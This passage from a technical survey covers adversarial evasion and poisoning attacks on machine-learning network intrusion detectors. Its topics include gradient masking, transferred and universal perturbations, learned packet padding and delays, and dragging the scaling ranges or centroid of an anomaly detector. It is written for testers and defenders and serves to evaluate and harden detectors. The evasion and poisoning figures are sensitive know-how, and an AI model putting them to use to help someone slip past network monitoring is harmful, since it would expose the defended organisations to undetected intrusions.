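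Masking can happen by accident when a classifier becomes extremely confident, as Croce and Hein (2020) describe in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. In the formula for FGSM above, 1 − p(malicious) shrinks towards zero, and in single-precision arithmetic it rounds to exactly zero once the margin passes about 17. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack returns the original flow and the tester records a success for the detector. Croce and Hein showed the effect on an image classifier that looked robust. Nearly all its gradients were zero, and dividing its output scores by a constant made the attack work much better without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

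This could matter more for A2C and TRPO than for DQN. A DQN's margin should settle near 2, because the rewards fix the size of its Q-values. When an algorithm adjusts probabilities directly, its expected reward keeps rising slightly as the correct label's probability approaches 1, so its margins can keep growing. Since A2C and TRPO were also the algorithms that looked robust on UNSW-NB15, masking is a serious alternative to fitting as an explanation for that result.

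Black-box attacks can help check whether a target only hides its gradients, because changes computed on a substitute agent don't use those gradients. If it does, the transferred changes should often work better than a direct attack, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign.

Merzouk, Neal and colleagues ran these tests for four of the algorithms. The table shows the FNR on UNSW-NB15 with BIM at ε = 0.1. When the substitute and target use the same algorithm, they are separately trained agents. The transfer results seem to match the study's largest networks, which have eight layers of 256 units, so the last row shows the results of attacking those networks directly.

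| Changes computed on | Target DQN | Target PPO | Target TRPO | Target A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN substitute | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| PPO substitute | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| TRPO substitute | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| A2C substitute | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| The target itself | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

The direct attack did best against every target, so the warning sign is absent. Changes computed on the A2C substitute made TRPO agents miss 46% of attacks, up from at most about 10%, given their clean F1 score of 0.95. This is further evidence, because if A2C's gradients had vanished altogether, BIM would have left the flows unchanged and TRPO would have caught them as usual. A control with random changes of the same size would strengthen this argument, since noise alone may fool TRPO some of the time.

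The transfer results do not settle the matter, because A2C may just have different weak spots. Changes often fail to transfer between algorithms even when the target is vulnerable. Those computed on PPO fooled DQN only 30% of the time, although DQN's miss rate under direct attack was 92%. Huang and colleagues also found that changes transferred less well between algorithms than between agents trained with the same algorithm.

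Small TRPO networks need a separate check because the transfer results probably come from large ones. A tester could compute changes on an eight-layer TRPO agent and apply them to a one-layer agent, which had a false-negative rate (FNR) of only 10% under direct attack. A much higher FNR with the transferred changes would suggest gradient masking in the one-layer agent.

The transfer results also suggest that A2C may be harder to push towards "benign" simply because it leans towards "malicious". For every 100 attacks, an agent with an F1 score of 0.95 could miss 5 and raise 5 false alarms, or miss 1 and raise 9. The A2C agents missed only 1% of the attacks altered on a DQN substitute, so they probably missed about 1% of unaltered attacks too, and most of their errors were false alarms. A fair comparison would first adjust each agent's threshold so that all of them have the same FPR on clean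 traffic.

### Which attack would decide it

Athalye and colleagues give four more warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds changes that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget does not help, and an unlimited budget still does not reach 100% success. The last sign is easy to test on a detector whose features are scaled from 0 to 1, because a budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any malicious row into a copy of a benign one. If BIM still fails at that budget, the attack is at fault. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign, a large gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. The four-layer DQN shows such a gap, but the four-layer A2C agent does not.

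A defence can pass all these checks and still rely on gradient masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that showed none of the five signs from Athalye and colleagues, even though most of its apparent robustness came from masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports another case, in which the masking was hard to detect without rescaling the model's output scores.

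Two further attacks on the A2C agents would be far more informative than the checklist. One is BIM applied to the margin itself, which removes the factor 1 − p(malicious). The tester should use many steps and several random starting points. Croce and Hein's replacement for the usual loss needs the third-highest output score, so it does not work for a detector with two labels.

The other is a search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein include one, Square Attack, in their AutoAttack suite and allow it 5,000 queries per input. Square Attack was made for images, so a tester would need an equivalent for rows of features. Masking would be an unlikely explanation if the four-layer A2C agent still missed only about 7% of attacks after both, but the obvious one if its FNR jumped to 60%.

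Stronger attacks could well lower the detector's measured robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

### What the numbers bound

Merzouk, Neal and colleagues describe their test as a worst case, because the attacker may change every feature. They conclude that in practice the agents "can only be more robust". This would follow if FGSM and BIM always found the best change available, because forbidding some changes could then only make the attacker's job harder.

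But both methods can miss changes that work, so the FNR they measure is a lower bound on the worst case within the budget. Real attackers could exceed it even with fewer features to change. For example, FGSM produced an FNR of 0.48 against the four-layer DQN, while BIM reached 0.92 with the same budget. An attacker who could alter only half the features but searched more carefully than FGSM might therefore exceed 0.48.

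A high false-negative rate (FNR) is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than a low one is of robustness. The FNR of 0.99 for one-layer DQNs shows that nearly every malicious row can be changed to evade detection, although many of the changed rows may be impossible as traffic. The FNR of 0.07 for A2C shows only that two particular searches found few such changes.

A real attacker doesn't have to keep changes within ε. Someone who controls a laptop can stretch a two-second connection to a minute, which raises its scaled duration by 0.48 when the range is 120 seconds. But they may be unable to change a feature that depends on other machines. The test makes small changes to all the features, whereas a real attacker is more likely to make large changes to a few, and a detector that withstands one kind of change may fail against the other.

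## Checking that a changed input could be real traffic

A gradient attack treats the features of a flow as independent numbers, although many of them depend on one another. The laptop's connection in the first example sent 12 forward packets in two seconds, or 6 per second. FGSM could raise both the duration and the packet rate, because each change on its own pushes the detector towards "benign". The new row might then have 12 packets over 14 seconds at a rate of 10 per second, which no connection can produce. If a detector mislabels only rows like this, nobody can exploit the weakness by sending traffic.

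Domain constraints are the rules that a changed input must obey to represent possible, working traffic. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, attack flow data without applying these rules, so they present their result as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that somebody could send every changed flow. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises several earlier attacks, including one that put changed packets back into the traffic, for not explaining how they kept traffic valid.

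### Four ways to break a row

Merzouk checked what seven standard attacks do to the data. The target was an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, trained separately on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CIDDS-001, a 2017 dataset from a simulated company network. The thesis gives four criteria for rejecting a changed row:

- **Range.** A value lies outside its possible range. Changed rows included a reply of −200 MB, a connection lasting −22 seconds, and a time-to-live value of 474 in a field that cannot exceed 255.
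- **Binary values.** A yes-or-no feature takes a value in between, such as 0.1.
- **Categories.** A row belongs to several exclusive categories, for example both TCP and UDP.
- **Meaning.** Two features contradict each other, as when the service is SSH but the protocol is UDP.

The table shows the percentage of changed rows that broke each of the first three rules, in the order NSL-KDD / UNSW-NB15 / CIDDS-001. DeepFool looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) respectively minimise the overall size of the change (L2), the largest single change (L∞) and the number of changed features (L0). JSMA selects the few features with the most influence.

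| Attack | Out of range | Non-binary value | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, DeepFool | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| C&W L2 | 99 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| C&W L∞ | 74 / 93 / 99 | 75 / 93 / 100 | 28 / 49 / 0.2 |
| C&W L0 | 70 / 33 / 0.4 | 58 / 15 / 100 | 0.2 / 0.02 / 0.5 |
| JSMA | 0.01 / 7 / 0 | 32 / 68 / 0.7 | 31 / 68 / 0.7 |

Merzouk did not count contradictions in meaning, because that would take a rule for every related group of features.

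The range figures make the attacks look worse than they need to. Merzouk ran them without clipping, so a feature that starts at its minimum leaves the range as soon as FGSM lowers it. Clipping would prevent this with one line of code. The permitted range also ran only from the smallest to the largest value in the test data, so the check would reject a possible connection that lasted longer than any in the dataset. Clipping does not fix the problems in the other two columns, since a protocol feature raised from 0 to 0.1 is still meaningless.

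Passing the three checks is weak evidence that a changed input could be real traffic. On CIDDS-001, JSMA changed about two features per row and cut the detection rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. Over 98% of the changed rows passed all three checks, even assuming that no row failed more than one. Whether any of these rows could be real traffic depends on another rule, and nobody counted how many rows broke it.

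In this experiment, FGSM, BIM and JSMA all lowered the detection rate on UNSW-NB15 from 88.01% to 11.99%, and FGSM lowered it on NSL-KDD from 74.20% to 25.80%. Merzouk found no clear reason why such different attacks gave the same result, but the rates before and after add up to 100% on both datasets, so a likely reason is that the attacks pushed every row away from the label the model had given it. That would swap the detected attacks with the missed ones. A real attacker would leave the missed attacks unchanged, and the detection rate would fall to almost zero.

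### Recomputing the dependent features

Zhang and colleagues build part of the fourth rule into their attack on a DQN detector. They sort the detector's 76 features into three groups. The attacker may change five of them directly: the packet and byte counts in each direction, and the duration. Eight more depend on those five, so the attack has to recompute them. The other 63 stay fixed.

Suppose a malicious flow lasts two seconds and carries 9,000 bytes, with 3,000 in 10 forward packets and 6,000 in 8 backward packets. The attacker adds 1,000 bytes of padding to the forward packets and stretches the connection to four seconds.

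| Feature | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | Changeable | 10 | 10 |
| Backward packets | Changeable | 8 | 8 |
| Forward bytes | Changeable | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Backward bytes | Changeable | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Duration | Changeable | 2 s | 4 s |
| Forward packets per second | Dependent | 5 | 2.5 |
| Backward packets per second | Dependent | 4 | 2 |
| All packets per second | Dependent | 9 | 4.5 |
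| Bytes per second | Dependent | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Average packet size | Dependent | 500 | 556 |
| Average forward size | Dependent | 300 | 400 |
| Average backward size | Dependent | 750 | 750 |
| Backward/forward packets, rounded down | Dependent | 0 | 0 |

The two edits changed six other features, whether or not those changes helped the attacker. Unconstrained FGSM would have set each of the six to the value that helped the attacker most.

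Against this 99.78% accurate detector, the constraints reduced BIM's effect by more than half, and both FGSM and BIM levelled off at an FNR of about 40% for budgets up to ε = 0.04. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tests need realistic constraints. However, their next experiment gives reason to doubt how much the constraints protect the detector.

### One change for every flow

FGSM and BIM compute a new change for each flow, which takes time and requires access to the model. A universal perturbation is a single change that misleads a detector on many inputs. An attacker could compute it in advance and then apply the same padding and delay to every flow.

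To find a single perturbation that changes the labels of many flows, Zhang and colleagues draw about 600 flows from the training data and start with a perturbation of zero. They go through the flows in turn, and whenever the current perturbation fails to change a flow's label, they compute an FGSM step towards "benign", restricted to the changeable features. They add this step to the perturbation and cut the total back to the budget. They repeat the process until the perturbation changes enough labels or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

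They also tried an objective based on correlation for these steps. The table gives the approximate FNR for each attack under the constraints, averaged over 80 runs for the universal attacks.

| Budget ε | FGSM and BIM | Universal, usual loss | Universal, correlation objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.025 | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.040 | 40% | 40% | 90% |

The correlation attack had already reached about 90% at ε = 0.03. The detector's accuracy was still 65% at that point because it kept labelling benign flows correctly. If duration ranges from 0 to 120 seconds, an ε of 0.03 allows it to change by up to 3.6 seconds.

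Surprisingly, a shared change beats one tailored to each flow. The universal perturbation lies within the same budget and obeys the same rules as BIM's changes, so a perfect search for each flow would reach an FNR of at least 90%. BIM therefore missed changes that would have worked for about half of the malicious flows. One possible reason is that it follows the gradient of the changeable features without accounting for how the recomputation changes the other eight. Much of the drop that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the constraints may be a failure of BIM, since the constraints can have prevented evasion for at most about 10% of the malicious flows at that budget.

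### Why correlation works as an objective

The usual loss measures how far the detector is from answering "benign". The correlation objective instead compares two internal responses of the network. One is its response to the altered flow x + δ, and the other is its response to the perturbation δ alone, fed in as if it were a flow. Each response is a list of 64 numbers, h, from the last hidden layer, and the attack tries to maximise

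J = PCC(h(δ), h(x + δ))

The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) of two lists u and v is

PCC(u, v) = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √(Σ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σ (vᵢ − v̄)²)

where ū and v̄ are the averages. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1. A high J means that the network responds to the altered flow in much the same pattern as it does to the perturbation alone, and the flow's own features hardly matter. That suits a universal attack, which has to work whatever the flow looks like.

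Zhang and colleagues noticed that this correlation rose with the success of their first universal attack, and then made increasing it the attack's objective. The correlation reached 0.82 at ε = 0.04, against about 0.6 for FGSM, BIM and the first universal attack. Attacks using two other objectives, which maximise the activity of the network's neurons, reached an FNR of about 75%. Attacks using two objectives that make the network respond differently to the altered flow than to the original reached about 45%.

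The objective J does not include the label "benign". Making every flow resemble δ hides attacks only if the detector classifies δ as benign, so the method could fail against a detector that flags a row of values near zero as suspicious. A tester who gets a poor result with this objective should check how the detector labels δ before crediting the detector with resisting the attack.

### Aiming for the middle of the misclassified region

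A successor by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, keeps the three feature groups and changes the objective again. It starts from probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random change within the budget leaves the correct label in place:

PR(x, ε) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the detector and y the true label. If 970 of 1,000 random changes leave a malicious flow detected, its PR is about 0.97. A worst-case test would fail that flow because of the other 30.

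The attack searches for an altered flow x + δ surrounded only by points that the detector mislabels, so that PR is zero out to some radius k, and tries to make k as large as possible. A larger k allows the same perturbation to hide more malicious flows. If another malicious flow x′ lies within k of x, adding δ to both keeps them the same distance apart, so x′ + δ lies within k of x + δ and is also mislabelled.

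In practice, the attack runs PGD ten times from different starting points. From each result, it moves back until the detector gives the right label again, and records the distance as k. It keeps the candidate with the largest k and follows the gradient to increase k further. This search may miss a nearer point that the detector labels correctly, so the measured k can be too large, and the paper's "misclassification-guaranteed" region is an estimate.

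A second version, PX-UAP, estimates which features contribute most to the label "benign" and gives them more of the budget. It worked best when it concentrated on the top three.

The budgets in the two papers are not comparable, because ε limits each feature separately in the 2025 experiments, while in 2026 it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Moving all 13 changeable and dependent features by 0.03 gives a length of 0.03 × √13 ≈ 0.11. At a length of 0.09, the new attack and the correlation attack both reached an FNR of 0.72. At larger budgets the new attack did better, and the detector's F1 score fell below 0.3 once the budget passed 0.13. If there are few false alarms, an F1 score below 0.3 means an FNR above 0.82.

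Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack on two other datasets. The FNR reached about 0.78 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.43 on NSL-KDD, where they allowed a perturbation budget of up to 0.45. The perturbation may have added only about 15 percentage points to the NSL-KDD figure, because the detectors of Merzouk and of Alavizadeh and colleagues missed 26% to 28% of unmodified attacks on that dataset. The paper lists its feature groups only for CICIDS2018, so it is unclear which features the attack was allowed to change on the other two datasets.

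The transfer tests used four agents trained on CICIDS2018: two DQNs of different sizes, a PPO agent and an A2C agent. Perturbations computed on one agent also misled the others at ε = 0.15, the largest budget in the main experiments. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need access to the target's parameters. But the agents shared a dataset and a feature pipeline, and the attacker in this study knows the preprocessing. An outsider who had to guess the scaling would probably do worse.

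### Relations that the groups leave out

A row can still be inconsistent after eight features are recomputed. In the worked example, the 18 packets have 17 gaps between them, so when the duration rises from two seconds to four, the mean gap should rise from 2/17 ≈ 0.118 seconds to 4/17 ≈ 0.235. But the scheme keeps the packet gaps fixed, so the mean stays at 0.118. The mean forward packet length, which is the forward bytes divided by the forward packets, also stays at 300 when it should rise to 400 along with the average forward size.

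These errors could make the measured FNR too high or too low, because a stretched flow with correct gaps may look more or less suspicious than the row in the test. The attacker can also vary the spacing of packets within a flow, which the test does not allow. The same four seconds can contain evenly spaced packets or two bursts separated by a long pause.

A universal perturbation applies the same change to every flow, but the effect on packet rate depends on the flow's original duration. Adding two seconds to a flow of 18 packets lowers its packet rate by 4.5 per second if it originally lasted two seconds, but by only 0.3 per second if it lasted ten. The five changeable features can share one change, but a tester has to recompute the features that depend on them for each flow. The 2026 paper states this rule, but its pseudocode recalculates the shared perturbation and then adds the result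 to every flow.

The order of the steps also matters. Zhang and colleagues shrink the change to fit the budget after recalculating the derived columns, which can make them inconsistent again. In the example, stretching the 18-packet flow from two seconds to four lowers the rate from 9 packets per second to 4.5. Halving both changes gives three seconds and 6.75 packets per second, but 18 packets in three seconds is 6 per second. A tester can catch all of these mistakes by recomputing every derived column from the final rows and counting the mismatches.

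The scheme lets the attacker set the number and size of the server's replies. This is reasonable when the attacker is sending stolen files to their own server, because they control both ends. Someone attacking another company's web server can request a larger page but cannot set the exact size of the reply. For such an attacker, the test should treat only the forward packets, forward bytes and duration as changeable. It should also limit how far the forward bytes can be cut, because cutting them can defeat the purpose of the attack.

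*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises a more general list by Pierazzi and colleagues. A realistic attack must use only the changes available to the attacker, preserve what the traffic does, and survive the defender's preprocessing. It should also look plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues also describe side-effect features, which change because the attacker altered something else, as the packet gaps do here. Detectors that judge hosts together with their connections need further rules about which connections an attacker can add.

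None of these rules requires the new flow to resemble the old one. *PLAA* (2026) argues that similarity to the original malicious traffic matters little and that compliance with network protocols matters most. A small ε makes sense for images, where a person might notice the change, but the attacker never sends the original flow, so nobody compares the two.

### Changing packets instead of rows

A more direct approach is to change the packets and let the feature pipeline compute the row, which also updates any other features the change affects. *Deep PackGen* (Hore, Shah and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration that uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker rather than the detector. The agent sees the bytes of a malicious packet and makes up to 30 changes, each chosen from a permitted set of edits to header fields and padding. It earns a reward for each classifier it fools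 among three that stand in for the real detector. It may alter only packets sent by the attacker, and each change also updates the checksums that depend on it.

For each type of attack, the team then tried the trained agent on five newly trained classifiers, all about 99% accurate on unaltered packets from CICIDS-2017. Two of the five, a decision tree and a small neural network, were the same types as the stand-ins. On average, 66.4% of the packets that a classifier had caught got past it after the agent changed them. Success ranged from over 96% against decision trees to 16% for infiltration packets against a deep neural network. On classifiers and packets from the 2018 dataset, the average fell to 39.8%. The 2018 dataset has no port scans, which were easy to disguise. Without them, the first average is 61.7%, so moving to another network lowered the attacker's success rate by about 22 percentage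 points.

Some of the success came from poor features. The port-scan classifiers relied heavily on the time-to-live byte, which depends mainly on the sender's operating system and the length of the route. A defender should find and remove such features before worrying about clever attacks.

Hore and colleagues opened the changed packets in Wireshark, a program for inspecting traffic, and showed that they were well formed. They did not send the packets to a server to see whether the attacks still worked. Their classifiers judged each packet separately, so the results are little evidence of how the attacks would perform against detectors that summarise whole connections.

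A flow detector's final features exist only once the connection ends, when it is too late for an attacker to change the packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that predicts these features while the connection is still running and uses a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the next change. The attack evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time.

### What a learned attack costs

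Domico, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026), in *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems*, ask whether a cheap compromised device, such as a home router, could run such an attack. They train an agent in advance against a substitute detector. Once deployed, the agent needs neither the substitute nor any feedback. It sees only the attacker's side of a flow and can add bytes, packets and delay, but not remove anything.

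They tested it on four datasets and four types of detector, with limits of 100 kB, 100 packets and 100 seconds per flow. The table compares two versions of the agent, one trained with PPO and the other with SAC, against attacks that start a new search for every flow. HopSkipJump uses only the detector's output, and fuzzing is a brute-force search. All figures are averages for an attacker who knows the detector.

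| Attack | Success | Time per flow | Memory | Added bytes | Added packets | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (PPO) | 47.9% | 5.7 ms | 0.5 MB | 24.6 kB | 39 | 28 s |
| Agent (SAC) | 48.9% | 12.4 ms | 1.3 MB | 13.4 kB | 16 | 19 s |
| HopSkipJump | 54.6% | 368 ms | 14.3 MB | 4.0 kB | 8 | 3 s |
| PGD | 58.9% | 83 ms | 14.1 MB | 25.1 kB | 46 | 34 s |
| Fuzzing | 58.7% | 709 ms | 14.5 MB | 31.0 kB | 50 | 33 s |

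The agent succeeds less often than the other methods, but the PPO version produces about 84 successful disguises per second, compared with 7 for PGD, and took about 36 minutes to train on one processor. This trade-off suits an attacker using a network of small compromised devices.

Fuzzing's success is more worrying for defenders, because this brute-force method did as well as PGD. Within these limits, an attacker with enough attempts hardly needs gradients. But fuzzing could make up to 1,000 queries per flow, which is safe for an attacker working on a private copy of the detector and very risky on a live network. HopSkipJump succeeded more often than the agents while adding much less padding and delay, so most of what the agents added was unnecessary.

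The agents fooled neural networks 71% of the time but XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, only 16% of the time. An RL detector is also a neural network, so the 71% figure is the better guide to how it would fare. The 16% figure may overstate how robust XGBoost is. Domico and colleagues suggest that tree-based models give the agent little feedback to learn from, which would make evasive changes harder to find but not rarer. When the attacker knew neither the detector nor its network, average success fell by 25%, though it still reached 64% against one detector.

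The agent's actions correspond to real padding and delays, but the experiment applied them to rows of flow statistics and did not replay any packets. The server's statistics in each row stayed the same, although a real server would acknowledge many of the 39 extra packets over TCP, which would raise its own packet count.

The study also assumes that an attack still works if the agent only adds to it. That is doubtful for the high-volume attacks, such as flooding and password guessing, which benefited most from larger limits. Pausing for half a minute per connection weakens a flood, and slowing down a password-guessing attack reduces the number of passwords it can try in a given time. A fair test would report both the share of flows that evade detection and how much of the attack's effect remains.

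### Lowering an anomaly score

To evade an autoencoder, the attacker has to bring the reconstruction error below the threshold, because there is no "malicious" label to move away from. In the earlier example, the autoencoder rebuilt the flow (0.20, 0.90, 0.05) as (0.22, 0.30, 0.06), for a score of 0.12. If the threshold were 0.01 and the rebuilt values stayed the same, the middle feature would have to fall from 0.90 to about 0.47. That change of about 0.43 is far larger than most gradient tests allow.

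The rebuilt values change, however, because they depend on the whole row. An attacker can leave the odd feature alone and change the others until the autoencoder rebuilds it accurately. For example, a large upload may be hard to rebuild for a two-second connection but easy for a ten-minute one. Gradient attacks on the score can use both routes at once.

An autoencoder trained only on real flows learns from rows in which the packet rate matches the packet count and duration. It may reconstruct an inconsistent row badly and give it a higher anomaly score. An attacker who respects these domain constraints could therefore do better against such a detector than one who ignores them.

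Researchers often run these tests on Kitsune, a detector whose score is harder to analyse. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains that Kitsune divides its features among several small autoencoders and passes their errors to a final autoencoder, which produces the score. An attacker therefore has to make the pattern of errors look normal. In 2019, Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune with full knowledge of the model, using FGSM, JSMA and two other methods, but they edited feature rows rather than packets.

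In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han and colleagues (2020) ran the test on the traffic itself. They attacked Kitsune, whose features come from packet statistics, and detectors that use CICFlowMeter's flow statistics. According to Hore and colleagues, the attack uses a generative network, a model that learns to produce realistic examples, and assumes the attacker knows something about how the detector computes its features but nothing about the classifier.

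The study included two simple controls, one that spreads packets out at random and one that duplicates some of them. Gradient tests on feature rows need a similar control. If random delays hide nearly as much attack traffic as the calculated changes do, the detector has a more basic problem than vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

Han and colleagues also measure two evasion rates, one for the original malicious traffic alone and one for everything the attacker sends, including packets added as a disguise. Suppose an attacker hides 100 malicious packets among 50 added ones. If 90 of the malicious packets and 20 of the added ones pass unnoticed, the first rate is 90% and the second is 110/150, or 73%. The first rate leaves out the 30 added packets that raised an alert, which could still lead an analyst to the attacker's machine.

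## Testing for poisoned scaling, baselines and anomaly scores

To evade a detector, an attacker has to disguise every malicious flow. Poisoning changes the detector itself, so an attacker who succeeds may later be able to send the same attack undisguised. Poisoning usually exploits a detector that keeps learning while in use, like the accounting firm's autoencoder, which is refitted weekly.

A tester can replay several weeks of recorded traffic through these refits twice, once with poisoning traffic added and once without. After each refit, both copies of the detector score the same malicious and benign flows, none of which are used in training. The difference between the two copies' FNRs is the effect of the poisoning. A single run can't separate that effect from ordinary drift, because a detector may also get worse as the office's traffic changes.

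### Scaling ranges

Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1,000 in the training data, so min-max scaling turns a value of 900 into 0.9. If one flow with a value of 100,000 then enters the data, it raises the recorded maximum to 100,000, and 900 now scales to 900 / 100,000 = 0.009. All the earlier values are squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.01.

If the detector refits its scaling ranges but not its model, the model receives values near zero for every flow. Some attacks will look like quiet connections, while some benign flows may look odd, so the tester has to measure the rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. If the detector refits the model too, there may be no false alarms to reveal the problem. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs a malicious value of 900 as 500. If poisoning widens the feature's range from 1,000 to 100,000, the squared error falls from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.004² = 0.000016,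 and the feature contributes almost nothing to the anomaly score.

The accounting firm has some protection, because flows that raise an alert do not enter the refit. A value of 100,000 scales to 100 on the old range, and an autoencoder will almost certainly reconstruct that badly. But the protection fails if the pipeline computes its ranges before removing flagged flows. It also fails if the pipeline clips scaled values to 1 before scoring but computes the next range from the raw values. The extreme flow would then look like an ordinary flow of 1,000, raise no alert, and still set the new maximum.

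Even a correct filter only slows the attacker. If the detector tolerates values up to 20% above the maximum, the attacker can raise the maximum by 20% at each Sunday's refit, which compounds to over a hundredfold in 26 weeks.

The table compares some alternatives for a detector that has stored 10,000 flows.

| Scaling rule | 900 after one flow of 100,000 | What moves the range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
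| Minimum to maximum | 0.009 | One accepted flow | An innocent outlier does the same damage |
| Clipping at a fixed 1,000 | 0.9 | Access to the configuration | 1,100 and 100,000 both become 1 |
| 1st to 99th percentile | Almost unchanged | Just over 100 extreme flows | Ordinary flows can fall outside the range |
| Frozen minimum and maximum | 0.9 | Access to the configuration | The range goes out of date as traffic grows |

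Percentiles are less safe on a small network, because one laptop can open 100 connections in a few minutes. They work better if the refit also limits how many flows each machine can contribute. Clipping makes a huge upload look like a large one, which can help hide data theft. A separate yes-or-no feature for "above the limit" would keep some of the lost information. For a firm of 40 people, the best choice is probably to freeze the ranges and have somebody review them every few months.

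Recording which flow set each minimum and maximum lets an analyst look up that flow when a range jumps. This is more useful than an alarm on every change of range, which would raise too many false alarms because extreme values also occur without an attacker, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's data.

### Dragging an average

The next step is to learn what normal traffic looks like. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculate exactly how much poisoning an attacker needs against a very simple detector. The detector takes the average c of n stored points and raises an alert when a new point lies more than a distance r from c. Accepted points update the average. The attacker knows c and can add points, but can't change the stored ones.

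Let r = 1 and n = 1,000, and suppose the attack lies at a distance of 6 from the centre. The centre has to move 5 towards it before the detector accepts the attack. The best point to send next lies on the straight line to the target, right at the edge of the accepted region:

x = c + r · a

where a is an arrow of length 1 pointing at the target. A point further out raises an alert, and a point in any other direction wastes some of the push.

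If the detector forgets at the average rate, each new point replaces a stored point equal to the current average. The update is then

c′ = c + (x − c) / n = c + (r / n) · a

Each point moves the centre by r/n = 0.001, so the attacker needs 5,000 points.

If the detector never forgets, the number of stored points grows and each new one counts for less. After i points the centre has moved

r · (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)) ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

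Setting this to 5 gives i = n · (e⁵ − 1), or about 147,000 points when n = 1,000. Nelson and Joseph had proved this exponential growth in the number of points needed in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov added the result for detectors that discard old data.

Other rules for choosing which stored point to drop don't help much. Dropping a random point gives the same average result, and dropping the oldest one is no safer. Dropping the point nearest to the new one keeps the stored data varied, but in simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of points sent, and with many features it moved faster than under the average rule.

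The contrast between 5,000 and 147,000 depends on the attack's distance from the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov measured this distance for 20 types of web exploit, using real requests to a web server as normal data. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the region. For the furthest of them, an attacker facing a detector with 1,000 stored points needs 179 poisoning points if the detector discards points and 196, or 17 more, if it keeps every point. Kloft and Laskov also attacked a detector that stored 250 requests and dropped the nearest point. They never had to replace more than 35% of the stored requests, or about 88.

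A detector that never forgets also adapts slowly when normal behaviour changes. Suppose the firm moves its files to a cloud service and all its benign flows shift to a new average, close enough for the detector to accept them. A detector that forgets at the average rate moves 90% of the way there after about 2,300 flows. One that never forgets needs 9,000 if it started with 1,000 stored points, and 9 million if it started with a million. Until then, the outdated average causes false alarms and may let through attacks that resemble the old traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, since doubling its size n halves the effect of each poisoning point.

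### Limiting the attacker's share

Benign flows pull the centre back, which gives the defender a much better guarantee than slow forgetting. Suppose a share ν of the points entering the refit comes from the attacker. When the centre has moved by D radii, the attacker pushes it forward by ν per step on average, and benign traffic pulls it back by (1 − ν) · D, both divided by n. The two balance at

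D = ν / (1 − ν)

and the expected shift never exceeds this, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the points, the attacker can move the centre by only 0.053 radii. A shift of 5 would take 83% of the points.

For the 20 web exploits, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov tested the prediction on an exploit expected to need 15.2%, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. They argue that such shares would be hard to achieve on a busy website. On an office network, though, one machine can easily produce 15% of the connections. A cap on each machine's share of the training flows prevents this. If none of the firm's 40 computers can supply more than 1/40, one compromised laptop can move the centre by at most 0.026 radii. Three compromised laptops could supply 7.5%, enough for three of the 20 exploits if the distances were similar.

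The formula assumes that the detector accepts every benign point. In reality, benign points on the far side start to raise alerts as the centre moves away from them, and they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cut-off. If the FPR exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. The expected shift is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

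With ν = 5%, this comes to 0.058 radii at α = 0.5%, only slightly more than before, and 0.080 radii at α = 2.5%.

Such a small FPR is hard to measure. Kloft and Laskov used 500 held-back requests, so a limit of 0.5% allows two false alarms but not three. They suggest collecting new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate before updating the detector. The held-back flows also have to be known to be benign, because a rise in alerts on live traffic may mean more attacks.

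### Making large swings look normal

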